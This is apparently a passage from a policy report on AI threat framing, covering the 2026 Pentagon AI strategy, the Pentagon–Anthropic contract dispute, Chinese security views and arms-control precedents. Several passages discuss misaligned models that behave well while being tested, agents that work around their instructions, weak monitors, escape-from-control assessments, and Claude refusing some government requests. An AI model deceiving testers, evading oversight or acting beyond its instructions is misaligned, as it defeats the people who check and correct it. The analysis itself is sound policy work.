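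Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, so his order was concerned with who might use the models. Neither the order nor its withdrawal involved any finding about misalignment, the risk that the models might act against their developers' wishes. The order also left Anthropic's American staff legally free to keep running both models inside the company. An export control would not prevent a misaligned AI from doing damage there, since it could do so without any foreign customers.

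The safety work that followed was also mostly about misuse. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for harmful requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The company also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious such weaknesses are. Under Anthropic's proposal, a weakness would be judged by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily they can find and use it. These criteria would have helped in June, but they all assume a human attacker.

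Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. This could help with misalignment if the testers look for it. But safety staff are scarce. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It did not say which teams. If some of those people had been working on alignment, fear of misuse may have made the model harder to abuse but left fewer people to check what it would do on its own.

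## Military adoption of AI

Officials who fear that adversaries will exploit AI use export controls to keep capable AI away from them. They can also respond by getting AI into their own armed forces first. When Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, launched a new AI strategy in January 2026, he said the United States had to dominate military AI "so no adversary can exploit this technology", according to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*.

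A gap in this argument is that China's AI does not get weaker when American forces adopt AI too. Adoption protects Americans only if it deters an attack or helps to stop one, for instance by finding intruders in a power grid's computers before they do damage. That is a good reason to adopt AI that does such work well, but a reason to hurry only if the systems are already dependable enough to help, or if waiting would do more harm than a few failures.

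Hegseth's written strategy relies less on fear of what enemies will do with AI than his speech did. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, issued the memorandum on 9 January. In it, Hegseth describes military AI as a race fuelled by American commercial innovation, and he names no rival country. One of his seven flagship projects, on simulation, is meant to keep the US ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries", but most of the others are meant to speed up planning, intelligence work and administration. Classified annexes may contain more about particular threats. In the public text, the wish for military advantage looks at least as important as fear of enemies, much as public support for military AI depends more on its expected benefits than on fear.

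### Speed targets and testing

The memorandum sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Target |
|---|---|
| 30 days after a model's public release | The newest models are running in the armed forces. Officials must treat a supplier's ability to do this as a main criterion when buying AI. |
| 30 days after the memorandum | Each service, command and agency names at least three projects that will follow the flagship ones. |
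| 180 days after the memorandum | AI contracts allow the Pentagon "any lawful use". |
| Six months after the memorandum | Each flagship project gives its first demonstration with real users. |
| Every month | Projects report their progress, and officials rank a wider group of AI efforts by speed and impact. |

To meet these targets, Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers", including testing, certification and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in his speech that barriers such as "test and evaluation" now counted as operational risks and that "we are blowing up these barriers".

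The memorandum does not abolish testing or say which tests the board may drop, so its effect depends on how the board uses its power. Tests that Congress requires by law remain. The one check Hegseth added, a set of benchmarks for "model objectivity", is aimed at ideological bias, not at how often a system fails. Congress was moving towards more oversight. Both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill included provisions directing the Pentagon to develop rules for governing AI and set up teams to assess models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

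Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "alignment" he may have meant agreement between departments, since the surrounding sentences are about adoption rates and how fast the organization learns. An AI researcher would read the sentence as a decision to accept misaligned AI. On either reading, he accepted more risk in exchange for speed.

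### The dispute with Anthropic

The rule about "any lawful use" led to a conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic allowed military users some activities that it forbade other customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

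In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits. The company kept those two and gave up the rest. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he had three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

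Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

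Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts:

| | Section 3252, a 2010 procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere with the system | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early decision | Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation on 26 March. | The judges refused to suspend it on 8 April. |
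| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful, and retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one. |

The contradictory early decisions made it hard for contractors to know what to do. In mid-July the Air Force told several of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later they learned that they did not have to do so immediately, though the outcome of the litigation could change that, according to ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The New York Times*.

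The Pentagon continued to move away from Anthropic, and by September it was about to shift all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, so the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own contracts but could not enforce Hegseth's broader ban on doing business with Anthropic.

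### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a commander can't rely on a tool if its maker may object during an operation. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, which is what much of the military supply chain does. His description of the terms is broader than the two limits in the court record.

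Anthropic replied that a use can be lawful and still be more than the technology can handle. Legal permission to use a model in combat, for example, doesn't make it good at telling fighters from civilians. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that the limits were based on knowledge of how Claude behaves and fails, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He objected to mass surveillance partly because he thought AI made possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address, so part of his worry was misuse by his own government.

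The Pentagon's argument justifies choosing another supplier, but it is a much weaker justification for forbidding contractors to buy Claude for work unrelated to the military, especially since Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. Limits on use can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI remained a supplier while saying that its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' contracts may differ in who makes the final decision about use. Personal hostility may also have contributed, as Rasser suggests. Michael had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex".

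A stronger argument for the designation is that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. The majority on the appeals court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse military tasks as well. In their view the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The fear has some basis, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. But the Pentagon conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the problem is hidden behaviour, the Pentagon has reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly, which is hard to reconcile with treating tests as blockers.

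The appeals court's ruling could also affect safety work at other companies. If training a model to refuse certain tasks can make its developer a supply-chain risk, developers that want Pentagon contracts have a reason to do less of that training. Anthropic could afford to refuse, since it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, but a small company that depended on military sales might not be able to.

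The dispute is weaker evidence that fear of foreign misuse leads to racing, because the threat Michael described was an American company. In a memorandum of 2 March, he called Anthropic a "hostile party". Officials concerned about foreign attackers wanted to keep Anthropic's technology. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, kept testing Anthropic's Mythos model on American military networks and for operations against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official told *The New York Times* that giving up Mythos completely would be like "unilateral disarmament".

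Mythos also provides the best case for fast adoption. On 1 December Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved cybersecurity teams across the American public sector. Some organizations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). These are their own counts, and Anthropic has not said how many of the flaws were serious or how many have been fixed. Still, a person checks each finding before acting on it, so a mistake by the model does little harm, whereas an autonomous weapon's mistake may kill someone before anyone can check it.

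### How reliable is reliable enough?

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but the California court's account of their dispute contains no required failure rate, which safety engineers normally start with. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), an AI Now Institute paper, contrasts current practice in AI with established methods such as MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard. Under that standard, engineers eliminate hazards where they can, reduce the others, and compare the remaining risk with a defined threshold.

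Khlaaf and West illustrate such thresholds with safety integrity levels, a scale for how dependable a protective function must be. At the lowest level, it may fail in 1 to 10% of the cases where it is needed, and at the highest, in 0.001 to 0.01%. Engineers have to show that each system meets its threshold in the setting where people will use it. AI companies, by contrast, mostly test general abilities and look for harmful answers. Khlaaf and West think such results can't show that a model is safe for choosing targets, just as no single test could certify every kind of aircraft.

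These thresholds make the Pentagon's 30-day target look very demanding. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 0.01% of the time, testers need about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. (If the true rate were 0.01%, the chance of no failures in 30,000 trials would be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%.) That is 1,000 trials a day for 30 days. Computers can easily run that many simulations, but nobody can stage that many realistic field exercises. Anthropic also replaces each Claude model with a newly trained one instead of updating it, so success with the old model proves little about the next. The target is much easier to defend for office software, where a failure rate of 1% may be tolerable.

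Khlaaf and West claim that talk of an arms race with China leads people to accept lower thresholds. Their main military example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate models like Claude, and which ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This is one case, and they do not compare any threshold before and after the talk of a race began. Hegseth's memorandum, issued nine months after their paper, is better evidence for their claim than Task Force Lima, because it calls for less testing explicitly in order to win a race. It shows a willingness to accept more failures, but it does not show that more failures occurred.

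Khlaaf and West also blame talk of existential risk. They argue that AI companies and safety organizations have replaced questions about how often a particular system fails with speculation about the goals future models might have, and so gained the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. They think this also makes safety easier to dismiss, and cite Vice President JD Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future. The events of 2026 fit this part of their argument less well. Hegseth's memorandum does not mention existential risk, and Anthropic, whose leaders often warn of catastrophe, refused to support autonomous weapons for the kind of reason a safety engineer would give. But Anthropic had already supplied Claude for classified work, and Khlaaf and West consider such uses of general-purpose models premature.

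Military buyers could also raise standards, since armies have a strong interest in weapons that don't hit their own soldiers. Khlaaf and West quote a Navy official who advised against using commercial models in operations because of their security weaknesses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud providers independently test each new version of Claude before approving it for operational use. Khlaaf and West also point out that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones. If the Pentagon demanded evidence of failure rates from its AI suppliers, hospitals and power companies could demand it too. But officials are unlikely to insist on this while their superiors rank them by speed. Hegseth also wants them to measure AI's "impact" on missions, which could reveal poor systems, but only after forces have started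 using them.

### Unreliable weapons and misaligned models

Unreliability and misalignment are different problems, so evidence that the Pentagon accepts less testing of weapons is not, on its own, evidence that misalignment has become more likely. A program that mistakes ambulances for missile launchers does its job badly but has no aims of its own, and testers can find the fault by showing it enough ambulances. A misaligned model may do its job very well and still pursue a goal nobody intended. If it can recognize a test, it may behave well until the test is over, and another 30,000 trials would only make the testers more confident. A misaligned frontier model could also do harm wherever it runs, whereas faulty targeting software threatens people near its targets.

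Military demand probably does little to speed up frontier development directly. A two-year, $200 million agreement is small for a company worth almost $2 trillion, and Hegseth's memorandum treats the armed forces as customers trying to keep up with commercial AI.

The two risks are connected mainly because the Pentagon uses the same models as everyone else, or close variants of them. It has put a version of Google's Gemini on its internal AI platform and announced that xAI's Grok would follow. If such a model has unintended aims, the Pentagon acquires those too. The California court noted that this risk grows when language models act on their own with little supervision. One of Hegseth's flagship projects would develop AI agents for tasks from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A hurried evaluation could miss an agent that confuses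 its targets or one that has started to work around its instructions. After a failure, investigators might struggle to tell which had happened.

Secrecy makes both problems harder to correct. A monitor in the government version of Claude records a risk score for each request, but it can't stop the model, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If Claude behaved strangely on a classified network, Anthropic's staff, who are best placed to find out why, would learn about it only if the Pentagon told them. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, but suppliers can't report incidents they don't know about.

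## How China reads and mirrors the threat framing

The critics' argument holds only if China sees American policy as hostile and speeds up its AI development in response. Chinese officials do describe American AI as a danger, sometimes in nearly the same words that American officials use about Chinese AI. It is harder to show that this speeds up China's AI development, since its ambitions predate the chip controls. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy (2025), China's leaders already saw AI as a way to close the technological gap with the United States when a trade war began in 2018.

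### Threat language for a Chinese audience

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) examines official Chinese statements about AI and concludes that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public at home. Beijing rarely needs their permission for exceptional measures, but it does need provincial officials to spend money on AI and companies to follow its priorities.

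Zeng traces this language to old anxieties about China's technology and to the Communist Party's concern for its own survival, both heightened by great-power tension. If he is right, softer language from Washington would remove only one of the causes. He also thought the language could backfire by making AI policy inward-looking and nationalistic, which would hurt Chinese companies. If so, the threat framing might slow China's AI development.

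### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek

*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) applies the security dilemma to the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success raised fears in China that the country would lose ground to the United States and that the technology would threaten the official ideology and the regime. *A Reshaped World*, by scholars at China's Huaqiao University, expresses similar concerns, arguing that leadership in AI would affect the global distribution of power through productivity, technical standards and control of information.

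According to Zeng, Beijing responded by regulating generative AI to preserve stability at home and by building up its capabilities. The success of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek then caused similar anxiety in the United States. The table shows the sequence and how firmly each step is tied to an earlier one.

| Date | Event | Link to earlier events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips. | A response to China's military modernization, according to American officials. |
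| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. | None. It is a commercial product. |
| From 2023 | China regulates generative AI and promotes its own models. | Zeng attributes both to the fears that ChatGPT raised. How much the chip controls added is unclear. |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model. | Inferred. DeepSeek had commercial reasons of its own. |
| Early 2025 | Lawmakers and regulators in the United States and elsewhere move to block DeepSeek, mostly in government. | A direct reaction to DeepSeek's success. |

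American chip controls may have contributed to the alarm in Washington over R1, because a shortage of chips gave Chinese developers a reason to economize. Weber (2025) points out that R1 performed about as well as leading American models for a fraction of the cost and computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Transformer that Chinese developers compete on efficiency partly because of constraints on their industry.

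But President Trump's adviser David Sacks also used R1 to justify a decision that Trump had already made. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have been the reason. Sacks said afterwards that R1 showed Trump had been right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies.

Chinese officials wanted faster progress, but fear of a foreign technology also led them to impose safeguards, such as the security assessment that delayed Baidu's chatbot. These safeguards were meant to protect political stability, so a model that says nothing embarrassing to the Party may still have aims its developers didn't intend. But regulators who already review models before release could add tests for misalignment more easily than regulators starting from nothing.

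Beijing's stated answer to the chip controls is self-reliance. In April 2025, the month Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session to mobilize resources nationwide and pursue "self-reliance and self-strengthening", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). The timing is consistent with a reaction to the H20 ban, but China's aim of catching up is much older. China's rare-earth restrictions of October 2025 are a clearer case of retaliation, but they are a trade measure.

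The security dilemma may also be too generous a description of the two governments, because it assumes that each wants only to be safe. A commentary published by China-US Focus argues that in military AI both hope to gain from new technology, not just preserve the status quo. If so, reassurance would help less than the security dilemma implies, because a government that wants an advantage will keep pursuing it even after it feels safe.

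### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and top intelligence official, published an article on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. He called AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry among major powers (translated by Cowhig, 2026, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

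Some English-language reports, including TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'*, list five risks from the article. The Chinese text in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) has six:

| Risk | What Chen describes | Closest American fear |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | "Hostile forces" use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict. | Foreign influence through Chinese models. |
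| Cyberattack | AI finds software flaws in bulk and links them into attacks on infrastructure. He names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. | Chinese military intelligence using such models. |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies collect Chinese data with AI, and Chinese users enter secrets into foreign products. | Theft of American model weights, and officials' use of DeepSeek. |
| Monopoly | Certain countries hold others back with blacklists, technology controls and closed models, in the name of national security. | A world that runs on Chinese technology. |
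| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. | Biden's 2023 executive order covered similar problems. |
| Warfare | AI makes surveillance and strikes more precise, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. | Chinese use of AI in military decisions. |

The two governments worry about the same product. In June 2026 American officials feared that Chinese military intelligence would get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Three months later Chen cited Claude Mythos as a sign of the danger to Chinese infrastructure. He had good reason, since the National Security Agency was testing Mythos for operations against China. Each government mostly fears automated hacking by the other, so a better-secured American model would reassure Washington more than Beijing.

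Chinese and American fears overlap most when the attacker is a private group. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative (网信中国, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023) calls for joint efforts against terrorists and extremists. American and Chinese specialists also wrote together about such groups in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Chen mentions "malicious actors" only alongside hostile forces or foreign states.

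Chinese and American concerns overlap least on political security. Chen wants to protect the political system, including its official ideology. By that standard, a foreign chatbot that freely criticizes the Party is a threat, whereas an American official would see nothing wrong with one that criticizes the president. Chinese and American delegations could therefore agree to make AI "safe" and mean different things by the word.

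Alongside these warnings, Chen proposes stricter security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster work on AI laws, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But he also wants more research on chips and software, and opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers". TechRadar presents the article as a call for global guardrails against an arms race. Most of Chen's measures are domestic, though, and the chip research would help China compete.

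Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, takes the article as a sign that Beijing treats AI safety as a confrontation rather than a shared mission. According to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, he thinks Chen was telling Chinese companies and foreign competitors that Beijing would not trade political security or control of its data for an international agreement. American officials can be just as stark. In the same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter".

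Chen does not list the danger of an AI escaping its operators' control. The omission reflects his ministry's role more than the views of China as a whole, because a security ministry looks for enemies, as its American counterparts do. Other parts of the Chinese state use risk framing. When Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, he asked how people should live with machines that think and how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions, according to People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026). In September the government updated its AI Safety Governance Framework, and the new version explicitly covers loss of control.

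### Is China racing towards the same goal?

American laboratories aim to build AGI, whereas Chinese policy documents describe more ordinary goals. The government's "AI Plus" initiative does not mention AGI and aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services, administration and international cooperation. The country's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The March 2026 five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", which sounds less momentous than "artificial general intelligence".

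Spending supports the same conclusion. Zhipu, one of several Chinese companies whose leaders talk about AGI, had raised about $2 billion, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to reach AGI. The computer scientists Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao think that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world, so they are less likely to treat ever larger language models as the end goal.

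This is good evidence that Beijing had not adopted Silicon Valley's goal by early 2026, but weaker evidence about what Beijing would do with more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories while they have less money and fewer advanced chips. If the difference comes from scarcity, it could shrink as China buys or makes more chips. AI Plus also includes automated research and engineering, which is how American laboratories hope to speed up AI development. China could also have plans it has not made public. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China may well have very good systems that it keeps private.

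China may also come to share the goal because Americans talk about it so much. Werner argues that if Chinese leaders believed American claims that whoever falls behind will be permanently subjugated, they would logically try either to catch up or to stop AI development altogether. Werner is deducing what they should do, and their published plans so far suggest that they do not believe those claims.

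For now, the United States and China seem to be competing hard in hacking, weapons and markets, while American laboratories race towards AGI mostly against one another. An American company that cuts its testing to beat China to AGI may be doing so before China has joined that race.

### Chinese companies and safety

American race language may have weakened the position of people in China who want more caution. The China specialist Samm Sacks was at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan, which opens by describing a race for dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. This is a single remark, but it describes how threat framing in one country could reduce safety in the other, even if neither government speeds up.

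Events since then have been more encouraging. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from December, cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently by Chinese developers, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, came with a published safety report. She then lists a series of changes within a few weeks:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, and became the first major Chinese company to include independent tests for the most severe risks.
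- DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest Kimi model.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added new guardrails to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

DeepSeek's assessment deals with misalignment, while Moonshot's change and much of what Zhipu and Alibaba did are precautions against misuse. Moonshot gave up capability, which is more persuasive than a published report. Alibaba's restraint is harder to interpret, because a company can also earn more from a model that customers cannot download. None of this shows that a Chinese developer would hold back a finished model for months after finding a sign of misalignment.

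Thorbecke attributes the change partly to the debate abroad about existential danger and partly to pressure at home, where officials have announced legislation covering AI from development to use. She also thinks the Party's desire for control helps, since the Party gains little from machines that nobody can direct. The same desire that makes Chen suspicious of foreign models could therefore make Chinese regulators strict about domestic ones. That counts against the critics' argument that a frightened rival will become careless. But a few weeks of announcements are weak evidence compared with five years in which nearly all models came without a safety report.

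### Are Chinese calls for guardrails sincere?

Some Americans suspect that China encourages talk of AI risk to slow the leader down. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, has accused China of a coordinated campaign to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and says lawmakers who call for more regulation are falling for it. His group has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning behind the suspicion is sound, because a pause hurts the leader more than a follower, especially if the follower can use it to copy existing models and build chip factories. Chen's article fits this reading fairly well, since he asks for shared rules, open exchange of technology and an end to foreign controls in the same piece.

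On the other hand, Chen missed an easy opportunity to ask American laboratories to pause. The day before his article appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly argued that AI capabilities were outpacing safeguards and proposed coordination between companies and democracies. Chen did not mention this, and there was no sign that he had timed his article to coincide with such appeals, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. He may have finished writing before Amodei published. The reviews and laws Chen wants would also bind Chinese companies first.

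Another sceptical reading is that Beijing wants to write the rules for AI. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* argues that Xi wants to export Chinese norms that ignore human rights, and is winning support by promising developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes. Beijing could still be sincerely afraid of AI, because a government can want both safer technology and control over its standards, as Bessent does when he says that only the United States should set them. Sincerity is therefore hard to judge from speeches. A better test is whether Beijing accepts limits that put China at some disadvantage and that foreigners can check.

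Suspicion also affects how each government would interpret an accident. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that when trust is low, officials may mistake an AI system's failure for a deliberate act, and that AI works so fast that they would have little time to check. Suppose an American model, pursuing an aim nobody gave it, broke into a Chinese power company's network. To Chen's ministry, this would look like the foreign cyberattack it already expects, and an American explanation that the model had acted on its own would sound like an excuse.

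## When fear of misuse leads rivals to cooperate

If a criminal gang had used AI to break into that power company, the Chinese and American governments would have had a common enemy. They could have shared information about the gang without either weakening its position against the other. Much of what governments fear from AI misuse also threatens their rivals, which is the main reason to doubt that this fear must lead to a race.

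### Positive and negative links

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a distinction from Buzan and Wæver to explain when national security measures help other countries. Two countries' security claims are positively linked if both countries describe the same danger and want to protect the same thing, and negatively linked if each describes the other as the danger. A measure against a shared danger can make a rival safer, even unintentionally, whereas a measure against the rival usually harms it.

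Suppose Washington decides that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon. It requires American developers to limit what their models can do in biology and DNA suppliers to screen orders more strictly. A terrorist who wants to release a pathogen in Shanghai now gets less help from American models and has more trouble buying the materials from American companies. The American rules therefore make China safer without requiring it to give anything up.

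But the terrorist can turn to a developer or supplier in a country without such rules. Each country's safeguards therefore work better if other countries adopt them too. Unlike with missiles, the United States has a selfish reason to want China to copy its rules.

Protecting model weights is harder to classify. When Washington makes companies guard their weights against China, the link between the two governments is negative, because part of a model's value to America is that China doesn't have it. But the same defences keep the weights from terrorists, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the defences make AI progress less likely to accelerate out of control. People in China benefit from this, as do people in countries outside the contest.

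How much they gain depends on what other models are available. If another developer publishes an equally capable model six months later, a theft would have given terrorists only a six-month head start. Secrecy can also alarm the rival. Katzke and Futerman's warning about superintelligence applies here, since a government that can't steal a decisive technology has more reason to attack the project developing it.

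Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that governments share an interest in keeping their monopoly on force, which well-armed private groups and uncontrollable AI would both threaten. Misuse by non-state groups and misalignment can therefore each give rivals a reason to cooperate. Misuse by a rival state, the subject of most of Chen Yixin's warnings, gives them much less reason. The Chinese and US governments already work together against some private criminals. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report, says that when Xi met Trump in November 2026, he said their cooperation against telecommunications and online fraud had produced good results.

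### Why great powers fail to protect humanity together

Nathan Sears's doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), uses securitization theory to develop an account of why states have repeatedly failed to take extraordinary action against dangers that could destroy civilization or end the human species. His main finding, according to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that whether states succeed depends above all on whether the great powers agree or are rivals. There is no world authority to act for humanity in their place.

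Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe an argument that great powers may reach consensus when the discussion is mostly about protecting humanity, but that rivalry takes over when it is mostly about protecting the nation.

The 1946 negotiations over atomic energy show how rivals can share a fear and still fail to cooperate. Under the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for cheating. Both governments said they wanted to spare the world an atomic war, but each one's preferred sequence would have left the other exposed during the transition.

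Other scholars explain such failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find earlier explanations of the failures over nuclear weapons and climate change unconvincing and ad hoc. They look instead at how people think about time, since calling a danger existential implies that humanity's time may be limited. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear powers are unwilling to disarm partly because states need a stable sense of what they are, known as ontological security. This is compatible with Sears's account, because Lewis-Jones also thinks progress requires better relations between the great powers.

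Sears's finding is limited as a guide to AI because agreement among the great powers is almost the same thing as the success it is supposed to explain. A government that wants to know whether cooperation is possible still has to ask what makes rivals agree. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree on biological weapons during the Cold War.

### The biological weapons precedent

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ended the American programme to develop them. He acted largely out of national interest. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and germs were a poor substitute because they act slowly and may spread to the attacker's own troops. Biological weapons were also cheap, so American research could have shown poorer countries how to threaten the United States. Public anger over the use of chemicals in Vietnam made the decision more politically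 attractive.

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union resisted at first because it wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time, but changed its position in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use this history to argue that national action can lead to international action, since a government can direct its own agencies more easily than it can start a multilateral negotiation. They argue that states first gave up their programmes for reasons of national security and negotiated afterwards. That is roughly right for the United States, although the British proposal came before Nixon's decision.

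That claim is wrong about the Soviet Union, which signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the truth in 1992. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also claim that the American decision lowered the absolute risk of biological attack worldwide. The risk from the American programme certainly fell, but the total risk may not have, because the Soviet programme was growing.

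The convention had no inspections, which made it easier for Moscow to accept but easier to violate. It also left Soviet scientists free to believe that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, said he thought the American programme was still running in secret until he visited the former sites in 1991, two decades after Washington had ended it.

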